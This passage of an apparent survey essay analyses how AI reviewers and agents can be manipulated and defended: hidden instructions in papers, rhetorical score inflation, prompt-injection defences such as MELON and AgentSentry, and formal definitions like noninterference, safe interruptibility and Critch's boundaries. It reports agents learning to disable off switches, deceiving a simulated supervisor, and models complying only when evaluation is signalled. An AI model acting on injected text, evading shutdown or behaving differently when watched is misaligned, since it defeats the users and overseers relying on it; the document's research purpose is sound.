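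Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 such preprints, often with the instructions in white or microscopic type. But changes in presentation alone can be enough to raise a score. In one case from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a paper 3 out of 10, then gave 6 to an edited version with the same two datasets, five methods and numerical results. The second review dropped three of the six weaknesses listed in the first and softened the other three. Claude had first criticised the use of "only two datasets". The edited version called them "complementary data regimes", and Claude listed this as a strength.

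That is a single case, and typical effects are probably smaller. The survey cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites another in which the same abstract received different scores depending on the style of its title.

### Judgment integrity

Qu and colleagues call the property that these reviewers lack judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the paper, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Write d ⊕ δ for the paper after an edit δ. The condition is

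J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant edit δ.

This is noninterference for a restricted set of changes. An edit is task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the answer that a correct reasoner would give. If C(q, d) is that answer, the condition becomes

if C(q, d ⊕ δ) = C(q, d), then J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

The definition is circular in practice because the specification already contains the right answer. A tester has to know the correct score before and after an edit to tell whether the edit counts. Anyone who could compute C could review papers with it and would not need the agent.

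Even so, the condition does not require the agent's scores to be correct. If edits can turn any paper into any other, it requires only that the agent give the same score to papers with the same correct score. An agent that gives every paper a 5 satisfies it, and so does one that gives the best papers a 1 and the worst a 10. Qu and colleagues also state the property in words, requiring decisions to derive from "user-aligned objectives", but their formula omits this requirement about goals.

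It is also unclear how much the correct reasoner knows. Suppose an author invents an accuracy figure. If C reflects the paper's real contribution, the false figure is task-irrelevant, and a reviewer who relies on reported results will violate the condition. If C is the best judgment anyone could make from the text alone, the figure is relevant and the reviewer may reward it.

In experiments, human judgment usually stands in for C. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers by language models than to papers by people. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human's paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the model's in 10. This suggests a bias in the AI reviewers, but the pairs were extreme cases.

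Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, compared the papers a GPT-4o reviewing system chose with those a 2024 conference accepted. The two sets were only 38.6% similar on average. The paper does not treat the mismatch as an error rate, because the same human reviewers might decide differently a second time.

A tester can avoid much of the circularity by listing particular edits that experts agree should not matter, such as adding a sentence of praise. Presentation-only experiments take roughly this approach. This still leaves room for dispute, because clearer writing may help a competent reviewer notice a real contribution, in which case a higher score is correct. Qu and colleagues respond to the charge of vagueness by arguing that the definition at least identifies a gap that existing defences don't cover.

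### Why controlling tool calls does not help

Under CaMeL, the reviewing task might have this plan:

```
paper = read_file("submission.pdf")
score = ask_quarantined_model("Score this paper from 1 to 10", paper)
submit_review(score)
```

The agent makes the same calls in the same order whatever the paper contains, and only the score changes. A policy that rejected untrusted scores would also reject every honest review. Endorsing any score that is on a list of ten allowed values would still allow the score to rise from 3 to 6.

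Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but conclude that it does not enforce judgment integrity. They explain that tool calls and arguments are structured objects, which software can separate from untrusted text or track with labels. A judgment depends on the untrusted text as evidence, so a designer cannot isolate the judgment from that text.

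They assessed 11 defences and found none that fully enforces the property. Five offer partial protection, mostly by detecting or removing injected instructions, which would not help against praise.

### Writing down what the agent may use

In place of a correct reasoner, *AgentSecBench* uses the leakage function from the kettle example, L, which returns what the agent may use. The term comes from confidentiality, where a system may leak certain information. For a reviewer, L describes permitted influence. Let O be a text the attacker chose, O₀ a harmless text, and Y the agent's output. Bad(Y) is 1 if the output is forbidden and 0 otherwise. For every attacker with realistic computing power,

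| Pr[Bad(Y) = 1 given O] − Pr[Bad(Y) = 1 given O₀] | ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

To apply this to the reviewer, let the forbidden outcome be a recommendation to accept, and let L return the paper's methods and results. If added praise raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 40%, the agent violates the condition for any ε below 0.3. Other choices of L give very different requirements:

| What L returns | What the condition requires |
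| --- | --- |
| Nothing | No paper may change the chance of acceptance by more than ε |
| Methods and results | Results may count, but praise may not |
| The correct score | Roughly judgment integrity |
| The whole text | Nothing, because only identical texts are compared |

The designer therefore has to state a choice that the correct reasoner makes under judgment integrity. The choice is easy for customer records, where L can return the lines labelled with the right customer, but hard for a paper.

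The size of ε also matters. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 11,565 submissions in 2025, according to Li and colleagues. With ε = 0.05, edits to all of them could add about 578 acceptances on average. The definition also averages over tasks, which can hide close decisions that the attacker controls, as in the tests of Jev.

A designer can reduce ε to 0 by showing the model only L(O), since two texts with the same permitted content then produce the same input. But if a language model extracts the methods and results from the paper, the praise can influence what it extracts.

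### Testing with exact markers

*AgentSecBench* tested two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, in three games. In one, a document contains an instruction to output an override marker. In another, the model receives a second customer's record containing a secret such as BETA_CANARY_0000. In the third, a tool's output contains an instruction to call a forbidden tool.

Each game had eight tasks, and each task had an attacked version and a harmless control. With six defence settings and two models, this made 576 runs. The models always output the most likely next token, so randomness could not explain a difference between paired runs. No marker appeared in any control. For each game and defence, the table gives the number of violations in the 16 attacked runs.

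| Defence | Override | Secret | Forbidden tool | Total of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| Removing other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marking the untrusted text reduced forbidden tool calls but tripled the number of leaked secrets, though the samples are small. The combined defence was almost certain to record zero failures because it deletes the marker before the model sees it. The model could then fail only by generating the same string on its own.

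The override game comes closest to testing a change of objective, but the undefended models never obeyed the override, so the defences had nothing to prevent. The paper acknowledges that matching exact strings would also miss a paraphrased secret. Self-praise that raises a review score produces no marker, so this kind of matching could not detect it. The general definition could be used to detect it if someone specified L and chose a predicate about scores.

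### Running a program twice

Paired runs can also be used to enforce noninterference. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run a program once for each security level. With two levels, the public copy receives a default value in place of every secret, and only this copy may produce public outputs. The secret copy receives the real inputs and produces only secret outputs.

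In their example, a malicious script in a web mail client reads the user's message and puts its text into the address of an image, along with a digit that shows whether the message contains "abc". When the browser fetches the image, the owner of the site hosting it receives both. Under secure multi-execution, the copy of the script that fetches the image never receives the message, so both the explicit flow (the text) and the implicit flow (the digit) disappear.

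Devriese and Piessens prove two theorems about secure multi-execution for a small deterministic language. First, every program run this way satisfies noninterference, and this covers timing too if the public copy runs first and never waits for the secret one. Second, if a program already satisfied noninterference and secrets did not affect whether it finished, any run that finishes normally has the same inputs and outputs under secure multi-execution. The no-sensitive-upgrade check, by contrast, stops some harmless programs.

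The main drawback is the extra computation. Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay. In the browser experiment, some programs ran faster than usual because the copies could wait for different inputs at the same time.

To protect integrity, the copy that makes trusted decisions would receive a blank in place of untrusted text. A reviewing agent would then see a blank page for every paper and give them all the same score. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the technique to allow declassification. A reviewing agent could similarly give its trusted copy L(O) instead of a blank, but this again requires a reliable way to extract the permitted content.

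### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, also run an agent twice, but they hide the user's request and leave the untrusted text in place. They reason that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the attacker's text, so the action should persist when the request is gone. MELON works as follows:

1. Before each step, it runs the agent a second time with a neutral request to summarise the tool results and follow any instructions in them.
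2. It stores the tool calls from this masked run, because the original run may obey the attacker several steps later.
3. It compares each tool call in the original run with the stored calls, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.
4. If any pair scores above 0.8, it stops the agent before the call runs.

In the inbox example, the masked run would still forward the user's ten messages, so MELON should block the forwarding. Noninterference holds the request constant and varies the untrusted text, while MELON does the reverse. MELON could therefore catch the faulty agent that buys a gift card no matter what anyone asks, an agent that noninterference allows.

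Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four types of attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, later tested it on a larger version of the benchmark with three types. Both teams found that MELON stops nearly all of these attacks, even though the second team was developing a rival defence. The second team also found a larger drawback to using MELON. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without MELON, then with it.

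| Test | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | False alarms with MELON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 1.0% | 50.4% → 30.3% | 23.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% → 1.9% | 40.2% → 27.8% | 14.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 1.7% | 57.7% → 41.1% | 14.4% |

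In the original test, all nine false alarms came from user requests to act on outside instructions, such as paying a bill according to a file. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks. But the user had delegated the decision, which a masked run can't show because it hides the user's request.

The title of the MELON paper calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that averages the results of n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. This version's error rate falls exponentially with n if the average similarity is above the threshold for attacks and below it for harmless runs. The inequality used in the proof also requires the runs' errors to be independent. An attacker who writes one text that misleads the model under every neutral request would break these assumptions.

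MELON would probably miss the self-praising paper because it checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. Even if the reviewer submitted its score with a tool, nothing in the masked run would prompt the agent to score the paper, because the praise affects the decision only in combination with the user's request for a review.

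### Removing the suspicious passage

AgentSentry keeps the user's request in its main comparison. Whenever a tool returns text, AgentSentry replays the agent's next step without executing any tool calls. It first uses a probe prompt to have the model identify passages meant to direct the agent, then removes them. It compares the agent's proposed action with and without those passages. If the action disappears when they are removed, it depended on them. The agent then continues its task from the cleaned text instead of stopping.

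In the same tests, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models. Depending on the model, the agent completed 72% to 82% of user tasks under attack, and AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. In separate tests with attacks that unfolded over longer tasks, 11 of 96 succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against AgentSentry itself. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two still succeeded, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. They note that replaying a step does not show whether a plausible fact is true.

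Praise is not an attempt to direct the agent, so the probe would probably leave it in the paper. The two versions would then be identical, so AgentSentry would find no difference. If a person marked the praise for removal, the same comparison would measure its effect on the score.

### What paired tests can establish

One pair of papers can show that a deterministic reviewer violates noninterference. If the reviewer's answers vary, the tester has to run each version repeatedly, because a single difference may be due to chance. To show that a reviewer violates judgment integrity, the tester also needs agreement that the edit was irrelevant. The rise from 3 to 6 violates judgment integrity only if the edited paper did not deserve the higher score.

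Passing tests cannot confirm either property. Suppose a tester tries a thousand sentences of praise and the score never changes. Another reviewer could produce the same results but award a 10 to any paper containing some untested phrase. The tester cannot tell from the results which reviewer they have.

Statistics can support a weaker claim. Zhang and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.39% for each model's attack success rate, based on zero successes in 949 attacks. This interval applies to attacks like those in the sample, but a real attacker can search for an exception. If one text in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 949 would miss them all about 39% of the time, but an attacker who could try thousands of texts would probably find one.

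Secure multi-execution doesn't need such tests, because the copy of the program that makes the trusted decision never receives the untrusted text. A reviewer has to read that text, and there is no comparable argument for a language model that does.

### When praise is evidence

A reviewer may also be right to respond to praise. Suppose 20% of submissions are strong, and the reviewer accepts any paper that it thinks has at least a 40% chance of being strong. A paper reports that leading experts admire it. If 30% of strong papers contain such a sentence and only 10% of weak ones do, the sentence is three times as likely in a strong paper. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

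(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.1) = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. The reviewer accepts the paper, which is the correct response to the evidence.

Now suppose authors learn that the sentence works, and all of them add it. The sentence is then equally common in strong and weak papers, so the ratio is 1 and the correct probability stays at 20%. A reviewer that still uses the old ratio accepts the paper.

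| | Praise is informative | Everyone adds praise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of strong papers with the sentence | 30% | 100% |
| Share of weak papers with the sentence | 10% | 100% |
| Correct probability that the paper is strong | 43% | 20% |
| Probability the reviewer assigns | 43% | 43% |

In both cases, the reviewer reads the same sentence, makes the same calculation and changes its decision in the same way, so comparing its answers with and without the sentence can't distinguish honest updating from manipulation. Whether the sentence is relevant to the task depends on how other authors behave, which neither version of the paper reveals. A reviewer trained to ignore all praise would be right in the second case but would discard useful evidence in the first.

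In both cases the reviewer is still trying to accept strong papers, and its rule for turning beliefs into decisions has not changed. The uninformative praise misleads the reviewer about the facts, as the false price on the kettle page did in the earlier example. So a violation of judgment integrity does not by itself show that an agent's goal has changed.

The edited paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 is harder to classify, because two different changes in the reviewer could have produced the same score. The phrase about "complementary data regimes" may have convinced the reviewer that two datasets were enough evidence for this particular claim, which would be a change of belief. Or it may have made the reviewer apply a lower standard of evidence than the editor wanted, which would be closer to a change of objective.

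## Safe interruptibility and Critch's boundaries: two definitions from alignment theory

AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has produced two definitions that resemble noninterference. Safe interruptibility requires that people's interruptions during training do not affect what an agent ultimately learns. Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary measures how much the outside world influences the inside of a system other than through its senses.

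### Stopping an agent while it learns

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns which ones bring the most reward. Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, and it gets more reward for the outdoor work. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The robot gets no reward while it is off, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage outdoor work. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

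Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Their setup has three parts:

- a function I, which decides from the history so far whether to interrupt;
- an interruption policy, which then takes over and might, for example, step back from a cliff;
- a probability θₜ that an interruption called for at step t takes effect.

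Some interruptions have to fail at first, because if people always stopped the agent in some situation, it could never learn about that situation. But θₜ, the probability that an interruption at step t takes effect, must approach 1 over time. The proof allows, for example, θₜ = 1 − 1/log t, which is about 93% after a million steps.

Now let hₜ be the history of an agent that people keep interrupting. Let V(hₜ) be the reward the agent could expect if it continued from there with its own policy and nobody interrupted it again, and let V*(hₜ) be the most that any policy could expect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, there is a schedule with θₜ → 1 such that, with probability 1,

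V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. Under both versions, the agent ends up acting as though it will never be interrupted again. Two training runs with different interruptions must therefore both approach the best performance on the uninterrupted task. This requirement excludes agents that do nothing, even though they satisfy noninterference.

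### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. They differ in how they value that next state:

| Method | Target for the estimate |
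| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, the action actually taken next) |

Here r is the reward and γ is the discount. If an interruption forces a bad action in s′, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a also gives 1, but an interruption forces action b, which gives 0. Suppose interruptions in state 2 take effect half the time.

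Q-learning values action a in state 1 at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Taking b once and then a is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent chooses a. With Sarsa, action a gives a reward of 1 now and an average of 0.5 at the next step, which is discounted to 0.25. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, so the total is below 1.75. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, so the Sarsa agent chooses b and never enters the state where people could interrupt it.

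Safe-Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change to the target, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can reach any state from any other, and it keeps trying every action in every state. They also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown.

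### Closer to noninterference

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a result that looks more like noninterference. They write M for the task and P for an override rule, which determines the action that is executed, given the agent's policy and the state. The equations that Q-learning solves contain M but not P. So, for any two override rules P and P′,

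Solution(M, P) = Solution(M, P′).

The proof is one line, because P does not appear in the equations. It covers interruptions, safety constraints, and damage to a robot's motors.

They tested four learning methods in three small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent could disable its off switch. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but the whisky then made many of its moves random. In the third, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted its real task if the simulated agent cheated.

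| Method | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Under simulated oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | no | yes | tries to cheat in both places and gets caught |
| Repaired Sarsa | no | yes | tries to cheat in both places and gets caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no | chooses the simulated task and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no | behaves in simulation and cheats in reality |

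Evolution strategies search for the policy that earns the most total reward, so they take overrides fully into account. The resulting agent earned the most reward in the oversight test by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that agents that get caught are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

The whisky test shows a drawback of methods that ignore overrides, since they also ignore their own impairment. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it values the next state as if it could still walk straight to the goal. None of the four methods does the right thing in both the first and second tests. A method could do so if the designer treated the whisky's effect as part of the world and the off switch as an override.

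Earlier experiments with neural networks gave similar results. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents in a warehouse grid where they had a 50% chance of being stopped in a corridor unless they took a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not, but the researchers first had to make it learn from the action executed instead of the one it had proposed.

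### A trusted interrupter and an unchanged reward

Safe interruptibility lets the interrupter control the agent's immediate actions and protects only what the agent learns. The condition also applies only in the limit, so an agent could evade its off switch for the first million steps and still satisfy it.

The interrupter is normally trusted. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that the agent respond only to a button or a digitally signed message, so that strangers cannot interrupt it. This trusted person can both reward and interrupt the agent, but only the rewards should shape what it learns. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can express this distinction because it can delete particular commands.

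The definition of safe interruptibility covers every interruption policy, including a hostile one. Under the theorem's conditions, an attacker who took over the override would control the agent's actions for a while but could not change what Q-learning eventually learns. But the theorem does not cover false observations or rewards, and a malicious web page reaches an agent as an observation.

An agent can also fail to be safely interruptible without any change in its goal. In the two-state example, the reward function is the stored goal, and it is the same for both methods. Sarsa avoids state 2 because it pursues that reward in a world where interruptions happen. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that, for almost any goal, an agent that treats the goal as settled has a reason to make human overrides less likely.

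Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Orseau and Armstrong describe a safe policy but not a goal that would lead an agent to adopt it. Their approach also needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson instead defines interruptibility as a property of goals. A goal is interruptible if it gives the agent no reason to prevent authorised updates to it, and if the same actions are optimal in any two worlds that differ only in what follows when an authorised update interrupts an action. The second condition compares two cases, as noninterference does, and the output it protects is the set of optimal actions under the goal. But the definition only constrains how an agent responds to its legitimate controllers, so it doesn't cover text from strangers.

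For current agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning loop and cannot be tampered with by the agent. These mechanisms don't depend on what the agent has learned.

### Critch's boundaries

Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines boundaries for living systems, with examples such as a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. The definition divides the complete state of the world at time t into four parts:

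- V, the interior, which Critch calls the viscera;
- A, the active boundary, through which the system acts;
- P, the passive boundary, through which it perceives;
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

Infiltration is the influence of the environment on the system that bypasses the boundary:

Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

I is mutual information, the measure of leakage used for the hiring agent. Agg combines the values over time, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. The formula measures how much information the environment adds about the system's next interior state and action once its present interior, actions and perceptions are known. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures the information that leaves the interior without passing through the boundary.

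A system with two input bits shows how this works. Let P be the bit its senses register, let E be a bit in the environment, and keep everything else fixed. The system's next interior state is a single bit, V′. Then

I(V′; E | P) = H(E | P) − H(E | P, V′),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

| How the bits behave | Next state V′ | H(E given P) | H(E given P and V′) | Infiltration |
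| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and E are independent coin flips | copies P | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| P and E are independent coin flips | copies E | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| P and E are independent coin flips | 1 if P and E differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| P always equals E | copies E | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

In the first row, the system responds only to what it perceives. In the second and third, the environment gets around its senses.

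### An injected instruction scores zero

Critch's definition is easy to apply to the inbox agent, though he did not write it for prompt injection. Let P be the outside text the model reads, A its tool calls, V its weights and memory, and E the rest of the world, including the attacker's computer. The attacker's email arrives as part of P. The model's next step depends only on V, A, P and perhaps some randomness independent of E. Once V, A and P are known, E adds no information about that step, so infiltration is zero whether the agent ignores the email or forwards ten private messages to a stranger.

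The formula would detect an attacker who edited the agent's memory files directly, because the definition rules out bypassing an agent's senses. It would miss the SpAIware attack, in which ChatGPT itself read the instruction and stored it in memory, because the definition allows deceiving an agent through its senses.

Critch also requires the system to follow a decision rule that keeps its own boundary and decision-making intact. An injection that made an agent delete itself would break this requirement, but one that made it work for a stranger might not, because "obey whatever the email says" is also a rule that maps perceptions to actions. The kettle agent had the same problem when Bel was the entire page.

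The same repair applies here. Suppose P contains only the prices on the shop's page, and E contains the rest of the text. If half of the pages carry the gift-card instruction and all show the same prices, an agent that obeys the instruction has 1 bit of infiltration, and one that ignores it has none. This example extrapolates from Critch's formula, and it requires a designer to specify which parts of a page count as evidence.

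People are exposed in the same way. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 summary of Critch's post, defines a boundary violation as infiltration into a person. By that standard, a chatbot that talks someone into handing over their savings commits no violation, because every word went through the person's eyes. A commenter objected that knowing hijackers can only come in through the expected attack surface is little help. The commenter's "low-level practical solution" was for a mind to take no outside input until it is ready to handle it, which is roughly how Fides protects its planner.

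### Correlation can hide a bypass

In the last row of the two-bit table, the system copies E directly, yet its infiltration is zero because P always matches E, so anyone who knows P already knows E. Changing E by hand while leaving P alone would change V′ and reveal the bypass. Critch's formula takes a probability distribution over histories as given, and forum critics objected that choosing it is partly subjective. A system may seem well protected only because the assumed histories contain nothing that would test it.

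Positive infiltration always reflects a real direct influence from E, because V, A, P and E together make up the entire state of the world. Zero infiltration reliably indicates that there is no such influence only if the distribution includes enough variation in E while V, A and P stay the same.

The critics proposed starting from a causal model and testing it with interventions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) develops such methods for identifying which variables in a causal model are an agent's decisions, and applies them to agents whose actions a human can override. Noninterference already takes this interventional approach, because it also covers input combinations that never occur in practice.

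### Boundaries that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski presented an objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, to defining an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a model, so that once the blanket's values are known, neither part gives any information about the other. Suppose each variable describes a small region of space at one moment. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on what it senses. A fixed set of regions includes some empty air if it covers both jumps, and misses part of the grasshopper if it covers neither. A model that already has a variable for the grasshopper would avoid this problem, but then the blanket isn't needed to find the grasshopper.

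John Wentworth replied that Demski's argument relies on too narrow a reading of Markov blankets, because the variables can be quantities such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Another commenter noted that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the state of the world, so it can move. Demski then partly retracted the argument, noting that it had wrongly assumed blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. The title now includes the qualification "Unless they're non-causal".

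The retraction leaves a problem for Critch, who needs causal direction to distinguish perception from action. Demski pointed out that variables defined without reference to a causal model may not provide that direction. Wentworth accepted that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is. One commenter suggested building a high-level causal model on top of the physical one, with a rule for translating interventions between them.

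For a software agent, finding the boundary is easier, because ordinary code assembles the text that the model reads. Dividing that boundary into perception and action is harder. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Critch's post, doubted that every part of a boundary belongs clearly to one side, since the system and its surroundings may both control it, or neither may. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more. For example, an agent's summary of a stranger's email looks like part of the interior or an action, because the model wrote it, but the stranger may have determined what it contains. If the summary counts as interior, the formula holds it fixed with the rest of V, and the stranger's influence on the agent's next step again registers as zero.

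## Goals held in a model's weights

Noninterference needs a named output to protect. The kettle agent has a record of the user's request, and a reinforcement learning agent has a reward function that a person wrote. A trained language model has billions of numerical weights but no variable marked "goal". Its context may contain an explicit request, but training can also leave it with tendencies that nobody wrote down. To prove that untrusted text never changes such an objective, someone must first specify it.

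Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goal, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn people's goals by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent, including a model.

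### One policy, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its irrationality. A pair explains the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

Suppose an agent must buy one of two kettles and always buys the cheaper one. At least three pairs fit this behavior.

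| Planner | Reward for the cheaper kettle | Reward for the dearer kettle | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | cheaper |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | cheaper |
| Picks the cheaper kettle whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | cheaper |

An agent that saves money could be trying to save and succeeding, trying to spend and always failing, or indifferent to money. Every agent's behavior can also be explained by the opposite reward. If a planner p with reward R produces the policy π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning. In fact, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

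Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. Pairs whose planner ignores the reward are even simpler, with close to the minimum possible complexity.

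This comparison assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases contain so much detail. The tie between a goal and its opposite doesn't depend on this conjecture.

### What happens to the decision-rule condition

The decision-rule condition compares functions from beliefs to purchases and does not involve a reward, so this result need not undermine it. If the function is the same on two pages, any pair that explains it on one page also explains it on the other. The problem arises when the function changes, for example if a page's instructions make the agent buy the more expensive kettle.

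| Explanation | Planner afterwards | Reward afterwards | Has the goal changed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent now wants to spend more | picks the highest | reversed | yes |
| The agent now chooses badly | picks the lowest | as before | no |

The decision-rule condition is violated in both cases. A condition that protected only R would be violated in the first case but not the second, although the purchases are identical. The decision-rule condition therefore protects the combination of goal and planner. That is enough for a user who only wants the right kettle, but it does not establish what the agent was trying to achieve before or after the change.

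### Assumptions and internal evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a method for inferring a language model's objectives, explicitly assumes that the model is more likely to prefer whichever of two outputs has the higher reward. It then calculates a probability distribution over reward functions, whose spread shows how much ambiguity remains. The data can count against a reversed goal only because the assumption excludes planners that seek the lowest reward.

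Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that experiments on behaviour could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

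Real tests are also finite, and a model may detect them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently on equivalent prompts without the signal. Passing a test shows only that a model belongs to the class of models that behave the same way under that test. Narrowing the class further requires evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

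Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, while it moved through text grids towards a goal square. They trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The classifiers identified about 70% of the cells, and their top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was pursuing the correct goal with a faulty map. The decision-rule condition requires this separation between beliefs and the rule that uses them.

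The evidence is weaker for goals than for maps, because the goal square was in the prompt. The classifiers found the model's representation of a request, not an objective held in its weights. Reading information out of the activations also doesn't establish that the model acts on it. In preliminary tests, replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once.

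A different test by Arghal and colleagues came closer to showing something learned in training. They put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Better tools for reading activations may not be enough to identify a model's goals. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong believed even a perfect model of a brain would not reveal a person's preferences without a function that maps the brain's state to beliefs, preferences and biases. A developer can inspect every weight of a language model but has no such function for it.

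### Fixed weights and changing dispositions

Let θ be a model's weights and let M(θ, c) be the distribution of its next output in context c. In ordinary use, software reads θ and never writes to it, so

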